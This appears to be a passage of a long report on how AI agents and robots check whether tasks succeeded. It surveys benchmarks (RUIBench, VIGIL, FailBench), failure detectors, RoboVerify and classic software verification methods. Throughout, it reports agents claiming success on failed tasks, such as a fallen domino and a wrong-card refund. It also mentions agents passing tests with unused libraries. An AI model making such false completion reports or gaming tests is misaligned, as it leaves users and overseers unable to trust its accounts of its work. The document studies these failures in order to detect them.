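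In one domino episode, Codex reported that it had placed four upright dominoes in a chain and that "one blue domino fell during handling." It still declared the task complete. The judge noted that the fallen domino was the one nearest the pendulum, so the pendulum had no continuous chain to topple. In another episode, Codex had to capture a black king with a white knight. It reported that the knight was lying sideways on the king's square, but the judge saw the knight near the edge of the board.

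A judge that rejected everything would also catch every false claim, so its false alarms matter too. This one rejected 4.6% of Claude Code's true completions and 1.3% of Codex's. Its verdicts were much more informative than the agents' claims:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| False claims the judge rejected | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| True claims the judge rejected | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 95.4 ÷ 29.8 = 3.2 | 98.7 ÷ 19.1 = 5.2 |

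The judge raises more false alarms on some other tasks. Bai and colleagues included only 23 of the 30 tasks in this analysis. They left out six, such as playing a tune, because the results are hard to see in a final image and the judge rejected many true completions. They also left out folding a T-shirt, which neither agent managed in these episodes. This selection makes sense for finding out whether failures were visible, but it removes the tasks on which the judge would have done worst.

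Judges of this kind do worse on a broader set of recordings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model scored 0.77, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact between parts. By the same measure, the judge in RUIBench scored 0.83 on Claude Code's claims and 0.90 on Codex's. *FailBench* also found that models tend to assume success when the images are ambiguous. A fresh judge may therefore share some of the agent's tendency to assume success, but unlike the transcript readers that Advani tested, it never sees the agent's confident wording.

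The agent may also have been unable to catch some of the false claims that the judge missed from its images. In the Tower of Hanoi task, an illegal move makes the episode a failure even if all the rings end up in the right place. An episode also fails if an automatic audit finds that the simulation behaved implausibly, for instance when an object jumps without anything touching it.

RUIBench's scorer can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) documents success checkers in other robot simulations that accept unfinished tasks or reject finished ones. If RUIBench's scorer rejected a finished task, the agent's true claim would count as false. This probably doesn't explain most of the false claims in the 23 tasks, because the judge reached the same conclusion as the scorer from different evidence.

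### Whether the agents looked again

Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. The rounded percentages fit only if Bai and colleagues calculated them from the false claims that the judge had recognized, probably 23 of 33 for Claude Code and 35 of 38 for Codex, so the samples are small.

An agent that didn't look again usually still had a picture of the result, because RUIBench's harness sends the latest images from every camera after each reply that moves an arm. In about ten of the 33 cases, Claude Code did look again but still claimed success. Requiring one more photograph would probably not be enough unless the agent also had to compare it with the task.

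Unlike the agent, the judge had no memory of the attempt and was asked directly whether the task had succeeded. The experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

### Checking every grasp and placement

Bai and colleagues then tried giving the agent more information about its individual actions. After each attempt to pick up or place an object, software used the robot's sensors and cameras to test whether the action had worked. In a sample of 149, these checks agreed with human labels on 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements.

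In one version, the software reported failed actions to the agent, and in another it also retried them automatically. Each version ran for 60 episodes, with each of the 30 tasks run once on each of two interfaces.

| | Successful episodes | Failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|
| No action checks | 44 of 60 | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| Failed actions reported | 44 of 60 | 13 of 16 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 40 of 60 | 15 of 20 (75.0%) |

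The number of false claims hardly changed, even though the percentages fell. Reporting failed actions removed only one false claim. With retries, the share of failures claimed as successes fell only because more episodes failed, and there was one more false claim than without any checks. The drop from 44 to 40 successes could easily be due to chance. The retries helped little, since only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

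The experiment had too few failures to rule out a modest benefit, but its result fits the difference between checking actions and checking outcomes. A robot can pass a placement check for each of four dominoes, but the chain won't fall if they stand too far apart or if the arm knocks one over as it withdraws. Finding these mistakes requires checking the whole row, including whether each falling domino would reach the next.

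A related comparison shows that agents can get better at a task without getting better at recognizing failure. Using three of the interfaces, Claude Code succeeded in 57.8% of 90 episodes when it issued one action at a time, and in 75.6% when it wrote programs that could observe the scene as they ran. The number of false claims fell from 27 to 19 because fewer episodes failed, but the share of failures it claimed as successes rose from 71.1% to 86.4%. As with the subagents in OverclaimBench, a user would still be better off with the programs, but would be less likely to be warned of a failure.

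### Finishing and not stopping

Some agents make the opposite mistake and continue after reaching the goal. *Done, But Not Sure* measures both errors with VIGIL, a test in which 20 models act in simulated homes. The agent sees through a first-person camera and receives no confirmation that an action worked. It is supposed to end each of 1,000 episodes with a report, such as "success", "open" or "off".

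VIGIL gives each episode two scores. W is 1 if the required state holds at the end, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 only if W is 1 and the agent also submitted a report that matches that state. The average of W − B is the share of episodes that ended in the required state but without a correct report from the agent.

| Model | Goal state reached (W) | Reached and correctly reported (B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
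| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 points |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 points |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 points |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but InternVL3.5-38B received credit less than half as often. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it never submitted a report and mostly kept moving until its steps ran out. Slow recognition doesn't seem to be the problem, because when any of the ten models in the main analysis did report correctly, it took an average of only one or two steps after reaching the goal.

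A small difference between W and B doesn't mean an agent's reports are trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of all episodes. It reported success so readily, whether or not it had done anything, that it seldom failed to report a real success. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress toward the goal, so they were not near misses like the fallen domino. The model may have misjudged the scene or reported success just to end the episode.

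One group of VIGIL tasks requires little physical work beyond looking at an object, after which the agent reports its state, such as whether it is on or off. GPT-5.4 satisfied the state condition in 92.8% of these episodes but reported correctly in 72.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 73.6% and 45.6%. Difficulty controlling a body can't explain those errors.

VIGIL also includes an experiment similar to the action checks in RUIBench. After each action, the agent was told whether it had been too far from an object to use it and whether something had blocked its path. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 percentage points more often and correctly reported nearly all of the additional successes. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in 23 percentage points fewer episodes, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points. It worked for longer before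 reporting and ran out of steps more often. This still helps the user somewhat, because no report is better than a false one.

Failing to stop after finishing a task seems to be mainly a problem of weaker or older models. Claude Code and Codex reported all 553 of their successes in RUIBench. In CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude Opus 5 agents reported failure after only two of their 126 successes, and another four successful runs hit a limit before the agent reported a result. These newer agents almost always report when they have finished a task, but they also report many unfinished tasks as finished.

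## How robots are made to check their own work

Long before language models could control robots, robots had software that checked whether the goal had been met before stopping. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes PLANEX, a program that supervised a robot called Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute. PLANEX ended a task only when it could prove from its current description of the world that the goal had been met.

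Robotics has since added methods that compare other things:

| Method | What it examines | What it compares this with | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution monitoring | A stored description of the world | Conditions for the goal and the remaining steps | After every step |
| Success detector | Images of the result | The instruction | After a step or the whole task |
| Runtime failure detector | Signals inside the robot's control software | Signals from earlier runs | During the movement |
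| Action verification | A proposed movement | Measurements of the scene | Before the movement |

Only the first two can test whether a task is done.

### Testing what remains of the plan

Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. It drove between rooms and pushed boxes. Its planning program, STRIPS, worked from logical statements about its surroundings, such as which room a box was in. For each action, STRIPS had a list of preconditions and lists of the statements the action should make true or false. It used these to find a sequence of actions that led to the goal, then passed the plan to PLANEX.

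Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how PLANEX derived its tests from the plan by working backwards. For a plan of n actions, the last set of conditions, K_{n+1}, contains whatever proves the goal. The set before action i is

K_i = Pre_i ∪ (K_{i+1} − Add_i)

where Pre_i contains the preconditions of action i and Add_i contains the statements that the action should make true. Fikes calls each set a kernel. If kernel i is true, carrying out the plan from action i onwards should reach the goal.

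Suppose Shakey is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan has three steps: drive through the door, drive to the box, and push the box back through the door. Leaving out permanent facts, such as which rooms the door connects, the kernels are:

| Kernel | Conditions | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (goal) | Box in room 1 | Stops |
| 3 | Robot next to box, box in room 2, door open | Pushes the box through the door |
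| 2 | Robot in room 2, box in room 2, door open | Drives to the box |
| 1 | Robot in room 1, box in room 2, door open | Drives through the door |

Before each action, PLANEX tests the kernels from 4 down to 1 and acts on the first one that is true. If all goes well, it carries out the three steps in order. If the box slips away during the push, kernel 3 is false but kernel 2 is true, so the robot drives to the box again. If someone has already carried the box into room 1, kernel 4 is true and the robot stops without pushing anything. If the door closes while the box is still in room 2, no kernel is true, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

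The same procedure therefore serves as both an action check and an outcome check. But it checks only what the remaining plan needs. If Shakey knocked a different box out of place on the way, PLANEX would continue with the plan.

PLANEX also checked its stored description of the room rather than the room itself. Fikes describes an imagined run in which that description has three errors. The robot has to push three boxes together, but it bumps into a box that is missing from the description. It backs away, photographs the box and adds it to the description, and PLANEX orders the same drive again. The robot then reaches the place where the first box should be and touches nothing, so it takes another picture and corrects the box's position. The corrected description shows the first box already beside the second, so PLANEX skips that push. Finally, a door recorded as open turns out to be closed,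 and STRIPS finds a route through another room.

In all three cases, the robot discovered the error by acting on it. If the description had wrongly placed all three boxes together, PLANEX would have stopped at once and reported success.

The researchers reduced such errors by simplifying Shakey's surroundings. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes boxes with plain painted surfaces, a floor with no visible markings, and lighting that produced almost no shadows. Hart recalls in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) that the robot's estimate of its position drifted as it drove, and that it used the dark baseboards to correct this estimate. He considers error detection and recovery a critical part of the software, because a physical robot works in a world "where things often go wrong".

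### Judging success from images

PLANEX needs a goal in logical form and software that can locate every object the goal mentions, while a learned success detector needs only images and an instruction in ordinary language. In 2022, Google's Inner Monologue system passed a success detector's results, as text, to a language model that planned the robot's next step. A year later, Yuqing Du and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, as the detector.

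Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian, a detector that compares images from before and after each step with a description of that step. On three real-world benchmarks absent from its training data, Guardian classified between 77% and 86% of steps correctly, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-4o. These figures count missed failures and false alarms together. When Guardian rejects a step, the robot repeats it or makes a new plan, which raised success rates in simulation and on a real arm.

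Recordings of failures are scarce, so Pacaud and colleagues made most of their training examples themselves. In simulation, they altered successful movements, for instance by preventing the gripper from closing. With real recordings, they kept the images but changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing appeared to have happened.

Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector can learn to recognize traces of such editing instead of failure itself. Guardian was among the 13 models in their FailBench test. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on edited recordings like those in its training data, but averaged 0.63 across all the sources and fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, on one of them. FailBench could compare five specialized models directly with the general models they were trained from, and all five did worse.

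A newer detector has a similar problem. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a vision-language model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. On 268 new attempts by the same type of robot as in training, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% and an AUROC of 0.993. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots absent from the training data, its AUROC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 the model scored before this training. A detector's published accuracy may therefore not hold on a company's own robots.

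Changing what the detector sees helps a little. In one FailBench experiment, a model first marked the part of the picture needed to answer the question, and the detector then judged a close-up of that part. This raised the best detector's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. More reasoning didn't help, and wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning than correct ones.

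### Detecting trouble during the movement

A success detector checks the final image, and by then a cup may already be on the floor. A runtime failure detector is designed to detect failures earlier by monitoring a learned control policy, the neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that computes a failure score from the policy's internal activations at each moment. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs after finding that a policy's activations during failures look alike across different tasks. In one typical case, the robot misses its grasp but still makes the placing movement with an empty gripper, and the score rises.

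The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a limit that varies over the course of the run:

limit at time t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the mean score of successful runs at that moment, and h_t is a margin. The researchers choose the margin so that the score of a new successful run stays below the limit throughout with probability 1 − α. Setting α to 0.1 allows false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs.

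This guarantee depends on new runs resembling the ones used to set the limit, and it doesn't cover how many failures the detector will catch. It can also allow many false alarms relative to real ones. If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the detector may raise nine false alarms. Even if it catches all ten failures, nearly half of its 19 alarms are false.

In simulation, the better of SAFE's two versions averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision, so it can run continuously. Some other detectors learn only from successful runs and treat anything unusual as a failure. This approach may suit a robot that repeats one job, but a general-purpose robot often gets new tasks that look unusual even when they are going well.

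Detectors of this kind are less accurate when there is clutter, different lighting or a reworded instruction. A later paper, *SAFECAST* (2026), recovers some of the lost accuracy by training on deliberately altered scenes. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers went through recordings frame by frame and marked the moment when the robot first clearly went wrong, so that they could test whether an alarm came at the right time as well as in the right run.

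A runtime detector never examines the goal. If a policy smoothly places the wrong object in a bowl, its activations may look much like those of a successful run.

### RoboVerify checks decisions, not outcomes

Liu, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *RoboVerify*, move the check to before the action. In their system, a learned policy does the routine work, and a language-model agent takes over when the policy fails, for example by dropping a shoe beside its box. The agent works in short rounds:

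1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model, independently proposes five next movements. For each proposal, it takes its own measurements of the scene.
2. Software combines the measurements and lists some figures for each proposal, such as where the gripper would go and how far that is from the nearest measured points.
3. The same model, in a fresh session, compares the proposals with these figures and chooses one. It sees the explanation attached to each proposal, which its instructions call an unverified claim, but not the reasoning behind it.
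4. The robot carries out the chosen movement for ten control steps, and the next round begins with new images.

The verification call judges a proposed decision. The simulator tests the goal after every control step and ends the episode when the goal is met, so neither the call nor the agent has to establish that the task is finished. On the physical robot, the model's instructions state that a request for another action means the task is not yet confirmed complete. The study therefore can't show whether RoboVerify reduces false success.

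Liu and colleagues show that the method improves recovery. They collected 520 episodes, each based on a real failure of a policy called π0.5 in one of three simulators. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed the interrupted part of the task, and the average cost per episode.

| | DeepSeek, one proposal | DeepSeek with RoboVerify | GPT-6 Astra, one proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
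| All 520 episodes | 19.8% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| RoboDojo (220) | 25.0%, $0.19 | 50.5%, $1.09 | 55.0%, $11.18 |
| RoboCasa (180) | 9.4%, $0.25 | 33.3%, $1.69 | 38.3%, $13.76 |
| PolaRiS (120) | 25.8%, $0.14 | 56.7%, $0.87 | 64.2%, $6.45 |

RoboVerify closes 83% of the gap between the two models. GPT-6 Astra costs 7.4 to 10.3 times as much as RoboVerify, but RoboVerify costs about six times as much per episode as a single DeepSeek proposal and two to three times as much per successful recovery. The extra expense makes sense if a failed recovery is costly.

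In an experiment on 120 of the episodes, DeepSeek succeeded in 17.5% with one proposal per round and in 20.0% when the software picked one of five at random. Success rose to 32.5% when the model chose without seeing the measured figures, and to 44.2% when it saw them. The model's choice produced nearly all the improvement, and about half of that depended on the measurements.

Small gains per round compound over a long recovery. If each round goes well with probability q, a recovery of n rounds succeeds with probability qⁿ. Liu and colleagues estimate q at 0.943 for single proposals and 0.983 with RoboVerify. At those rates, a 20-round recovery would succeed 31% of the time with single proposals and 71% of the time with RoboVerify.

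RoboVerify can't correct an error that all five proposals share. The proposals differed substantively in 44.2% of the rounds examined, so in the other rounds the model had little to choose between. The physical trials were also few. RoboVerify succeeded in 18 of 24, compared with 5 for single proposals and 19 for GPT-6 Astra.

In RUIBench, checking grasps and placements after they were made hardly changed the results. RUIBench and RoboVerify used different models and tasks, but the timing of the checks may partly explain why their results differ. When RoboVerify replaced the first proposed movement with a substantively different one, the most common reason was that the first risked a collision, a drop or a broken task rule. A retry may not repair the damage from such a mistake.

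### Where robots have it easier, and where they don't

Many robot goals are arrangements of objects, which a camera can observe independently of the software that moved them. In one of the RoboVerify tasks, food counts as being in a bowl if the robot has let go, at least 80% of the food's outline lies over the bowl, and the food's lowest point is below the rim. Some office tasks have equally definite goals, such as a refund to a particular card, but no sensor or database can confirm that a legal memo reached the right conclusion.

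Even in robotics, such exact tests are mostly available in simulation, where software can look up every object's position. In the physical RoboVerify trials, a human operator judged success.

Real sensors often can't supply the necessary detail. One simulated task requires a block to lie within 7 millimetres and 7 degrees of its target. The difference between a fully seated peg and a partly seated one may show up in only a few dozen pixels, and the gripper may block the view. The gripper's own sensor can be ambiguous too, since nearly closed fingers may be holding a thin object or nothing. Touch and sound could help. Four of the FailBench sources recorded force or audio, but the detectors in that test used only images.

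A software agent with access to the right database has none of these problems, because it can look up the exact card number on a refund. The refund to card 9052 was far easier to detect than a badly seated peg, but the agent did not check the card number.

### Which methods suit software agents

Runtime detectors are the hardest to transfer because they need a model's internal activations, which users of commercial models usually can't inspect. They also need successful runs on similar work to set the alarm threshold.

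Success detectors fit tasks with a visible result, such as a completed web form. A fresh model can compare the final screen with the request without reading the agent's account of what it did. But detectors did poorly in unfamiliar laboratories, and Advani's word-counting classifier got worse when moved between airline and retail conversations, so a business would need to test a detector on its own cases before relying on it.

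RoboVerify's approach could be useful before an action that is hard to undo. Before the shop's agent issued a refund, software could list the order, amount and card in each proposed call beside the values in the order record. The missing card number would then be easy to spot. The software would have to choose the right fields, and the agent would still have to check afterwards that the payment went through.

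PLANEX is probably the best fit for tasks that change records. In the refund example, the goal would be that the ledger shows exactly one refund for this order, of $80 to card 4417. The precondition for calling the payment tool would be that the ledger shows no refund for the order. After the timeout, the software would first check whether the goal was met, and stop if it was. If there was no refund, it would call the tool again. If $80 had gone to card 9052, neither condition would hold, and the software would have to find another plan or involve a person.

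These tests fail if the ledger is out of date, just as PLANEX failed when its description of the rooms was wrong. The software also has to get the goal right. Nilsson describes Shakey receiving commands such as "use box 2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK", which a program translated into a logical formula. If a customer writes "please refund me the $80", the agent has to work out which card belongs in the formula.

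## How software is made to check its own work

An AI agent can recover from a timeout and then refund the wrong card. Similarly, every link in a computer network can work properly and the user can still receive a damaged file. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) uses file transfer to explain why the final result still needs to be checked even when the parts are reliable.

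### The end-to-end argument

Suppose a program has to copy a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk and passes it to the network software, which splits it into packets. Computer B puts the packets back together and writes the file to its own disk. The network can lose, alter or duplicate a packet. Computer A's disk can also return bad data, the software on either computer can copy a block wrongly, and either computer can crash during the transfer.

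Saltzer and colleagues recommend an "end-to-end check and retry":

1. Computer A stores a checksum with the file. This is a short number calculated from the file's contents, and a damaged file will almost certainly produce a different one.
2. Computer A sends the file.
3. Computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk, calculates the copy's checksum and sends it to computer A.
4. Computer A declares the transfer complete only if the two checksums match. Otherwise it starts again.

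A perfect network would eliminate only the packet errors, so the program would still need the final check. Once it has that check, a better network reduces the number of retries but doesn't make the finished copy more trustworthy.

A network at MIT checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that pass data between networks, but it didn't protect data inside a gateway. Programmers assumed that the network delivered data reliably until a faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the owners had to compare those files by hand with old listings.

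Checks on individual steps still save time. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 500 packets arrives complete in only 0.7% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰⁰), so a program that could only resend the whole file would need about 150 attempts on average. Resending only the lost packets avoids this repetition. The automatic retries that probably shielded the agents in the Princeton study save time in the same way, but they don't show that the result is right.

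Saltzer and colleagues apply the argument to acknowledgements too. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message. Duplicates are a similar problem. A network can discard a packet that arrives twice, but if an application sends the same refund request twice, the network treats them as two different requests, and only the application can identify the second as a repeat.

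The file-transfer program can use a checksum to check its work because it starts with an exact copy of what the user wants. An agent given a request such as "please refund the $80" has no such copy from which to calculate one.

### Contracts

In Meyer's design by contract, the code that calls a routine must meet the routine's precondition, and the routine must meet its postcondition in return. An invariant is a condition that must hold both before and after every call. A contract for the shop's payment tool might look like this:

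```
refund(order, amount, card)
  require    the returned goods have arrived
             the ledger shows no refund for this order
  ensure     the ledger shows one refund for this order,
             of this amount, to this card
  invariant  refunds on an order never exceed the payments
```

A failed precondition indicates a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition indicates a bug in the routine. When a postcondition fails, the routine must either try again or restore the invariant and report the failure to its caller, and it must not return as if it had succeeded.

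This contract would have made the refund agent name a card and, like the PLANEX tests, would have blocked a double payment. But a refund to card 9052 would still have satisfied every line, because the contract checks the agent's request to the payment tool without comparing it to what the customer asked for. A contract for the whole task would have to name the right card, and somebody would have to write a new one for each request. Programmers find contracts worth the effort because a routine runs thousands of times under the same one.

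### Recovery blocks

A failed contract reveals a fault but doesn't supply a correct result. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, proposed a way for programs to keep working despite mistakes in their own design. A recovery block contains several ways of doing the same job, called alternates, and an acceptance test that decides whether to release a result. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, gives the example of sorting a list S:

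```
ensure   S is in order, and its sum is unchanged
by       quickersort(S)
else by  quicksort(S)
else by  bubblesort(S)
else     error
```

The program runs the first alternate and applies the test. If the result passes, the program continues. If it fails, or if the alternate crashes or takes too long, the program restores everything to its state before the block and runs the next alternate. If no alternate passes, the block reports an error to the block around it, which can try an alternate of its own.

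The test in this example is deliberately weak to save computing time. A faulty alternate could turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2, which is in order and has the same sum.

A weak test matters more than it may seem. Suppose each alternate independently gives a wrong result 10% of the time, and the test accepts 20% of wrong results but never rejects a correct one.

| Alternates | Correct result released | Wrong result released | Error reported |
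|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

Additional alternates make the program more robust, since it almost always produces something, but they do not reduce wrong results. With one alternate, the program leaves 20% of its failures unreported to the user, and with three, it leaves 98% unreported. Melliar-Smith similarly concludes that, in nested blocks, adding alternates beyond two hardly affects the probability of an undetected error, which depends mainly on the test. An agent with many ways around a fault and a weak final check should behave the same way, so false successes would make up a growing share of its failures as it became more robust.

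Recovery blocks also need a way to undo what a failed alternate did. Melliar-Smith's design saves the old value of each variable just before an alternate first changes it. A coding agent can similarly restore earlier versions of its files, but a service agent can't take back an email, and a refund may be hard to reverse.

Undoing is harder still when several programs interact. In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, Randell and Xu (2025) recall the "domino effect", in which a single error can leave several programs unable to recover. If one program goes back to an earlier state, it may cancel a message that another has already acted on. The second program then has to go back as well, which may affect a third.

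### Program checkers

An acceptance test is only as good as the programmer's judgment. In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan described program checkers, which come with a mathematical guarantee. A checker judges one answer at a time. Given a program P and an input x, it must meet two conditions, each with a chance of error of at most 2⁻ᵏ, where the user chooses k:

- If P is right on every input, the checker answers "correct".
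- If P is wrong on x, the checker answers "buggy".

The checker may run P on other inputs, but its own work must take much less time than P. This prevents it from solving the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake.

Rūsiņš Freivalds had already devised a test of this kind for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program has multiplied the matrices A and B and returned C:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
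    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

The last entry of C should be 50. To test C without calculating the product AB, the checker picks a random vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br). It also calculates Cr. If C is the true product, the two always agree. In this example, the checker has four possible vectors to choose from:

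| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

One trial therefore misses the error with probability 1/2. For larger matrices and other errors, the probability is at most 1/2. If the entry in row i and column j is wrong, changing the jth number in r from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in row i by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero, and the error missed, for at most one of the two choices.

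After k independent trials, the probability of missing the error is at most (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 for 10 trials and about 1 in a million for 20. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while a trial takes about three million.

The guarantee depends on choosing r at random after the program has returned C. If the checker always used (1, 0), a program could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. A coding agent that can run the acceptance tests while it works is in a similar position, as in the experiment where agents passed 222 tests with libraries that were unused or missing.

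Freivalds' test is also much stronger than the general properties that agents in the finite element study relied on, such as the symmetry of a matrix. But few tasks that people give to agents have a mathematical relation that exposes every error.

### The oracle problem

The checker could work without the correct product, but it had to be given the task of multiplying A by B. If the user had wanted B times A, it would still have approved A times B. Every method so far requires a statement of what counts as correct, whether a checksum, a postcondition, an acceptance test or an equation. The difficulty of obtaining such a statement is known as the oracle problem.

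Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, use a notation from requirements engineering that shows where the statement can go wrong. R is what the person needs, S is the written specification, W is a set of assumptions about the world, and P is the program. Successful development requires both of the following:

P ⊨ S  and  S ∧ W ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees". The program must guarantee the specification, and the specification must guarantee what the person needs, provided the assumptions are true.

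In the version of the refund where the customer writes only "Please refund me the $80", S is a refund of $80 on this order, W includes the assumption that her default card still works, and R is that she gets her money back. The agent's refund to card 9052 meets S, but the customer has closed that account, so W is false and R isn't met.

Melliar-Smith compared the assumptions behind testing, mathematical proof and recovery blocks, and found that all three share only one, that the specification is correct. He worried about that assumption because specifications were long and written in a language unfamiliar to the people who best knew what the system should do. His definition of a system excluded any that could determine its own goals, because nobody yet understood such systems well enough to consider their reliability. An agent that turns a customer's message into a specification is close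 to the kind of system he excluded.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers who have no oracle can have several people write the same program separately and compare the outputs, which is called N-version programming. If two programs agree, the engineers may assume that both are right, and if one of three disagrees, they can use the output the other two share. This works well if the programs fail independently, because two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would then fail together only once in a million.

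*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million random cases, and the researchers compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

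Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. Most were more reliable than their programmers had estimated, whereas agents are often overconfident.

But the programs often failed on the same cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight of the 27 programs failed together. One program failed on 323 cases, and a second program, written at the other university, failed on all of them. We would expect less than one shared failure between the two if their failures were independent.

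Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at the limited precision the task required. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

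The result has limits, most of which the researchers point out. They studied one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs that failed together may have given different wrong answers, which a comparison would have exposed. The researchers conclude only that using several versions gives less protection than the theory predicts, not that it gives none.

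The experiment matters more now that language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this has led people to experiment again with writing many versions from one specification. When one agent writes both a program and its tests, as Kimi K3 did with its misread material parameter, the two are less independent than the 27 programs, which each had a different author. The program and its tests can therefore share a mistake, and the tests will still pass.

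### Independent verifiers for agents' code

Sion and April propose separating the agent that builds software from the one that verifies it. Before any code exists, a person approves a list of what the builder's software must be shown to do, such as "retrying a payment never creates a second transaction". The verifier first writes tests from the specification without seeing the code, then reads the code and adds tests aimed at its weak points. When a test fails, the builder receives the input and the faulty behavior but not the test, so it can't write code to fit the test. The verifier doesn't repair anything, and a person makes the final decision to release.

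Their experiment, in October 2026, tested the verifier but not the human approval. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, for documents and payments, room booking, and equipment loans, and wrote its own tests. The verifier was either the same model in a fresh session or GPT-5.5. The researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected over five runs, and how often the tests would have blocked the release of a correct program.

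| Author of the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85% | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, without seeing the code | 94% | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, after seeing the code | 95% | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, both phases | 96% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 87% | 0 of 15 |

These figures correct for a fault in the researchers' harness, which ran some of the verifiers' tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. In one run, the builder diagnosed the fault and left its code unchanged. Without the correction, the two-phase verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 programs.

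In Sion and April's preregistered analysis, the two-phase verifier did better than the builder on 11 of the 46 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties. The builder tended to handle subtle cases correctly without testing them. For example, a shop can attach a label called an idempotency key to a payment request so that a retry doesn't count as a new payment. The builder correctly tied these keys to the user, but its tests didn't detect it when the researchers tied them to the login session instead.

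The evidence that a fresh session helps is fairly convincing, though the benefit is modest and did not appear in the loans service. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence on whether a different model helps, because GPT-5.5 may simply have been a worse tester, and it used little more than half as many tokens.

Knight and Leveson's result suggests that a second session of the same model might misread the specification in the same way as the builder. The experiment couldn't test this because the builder's program was correct in all 15 runs, so there was no misreading to repeat.

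The two-phase verifier blocked eight of 15 correct programs even though only 0.7% of its tests were wrong, because a single wrong test is enough to block a release. With 100 tests at that error rate, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 50%. This is one reason Sion and April want a person to see which tests the builder disputes rather than only a verdict.

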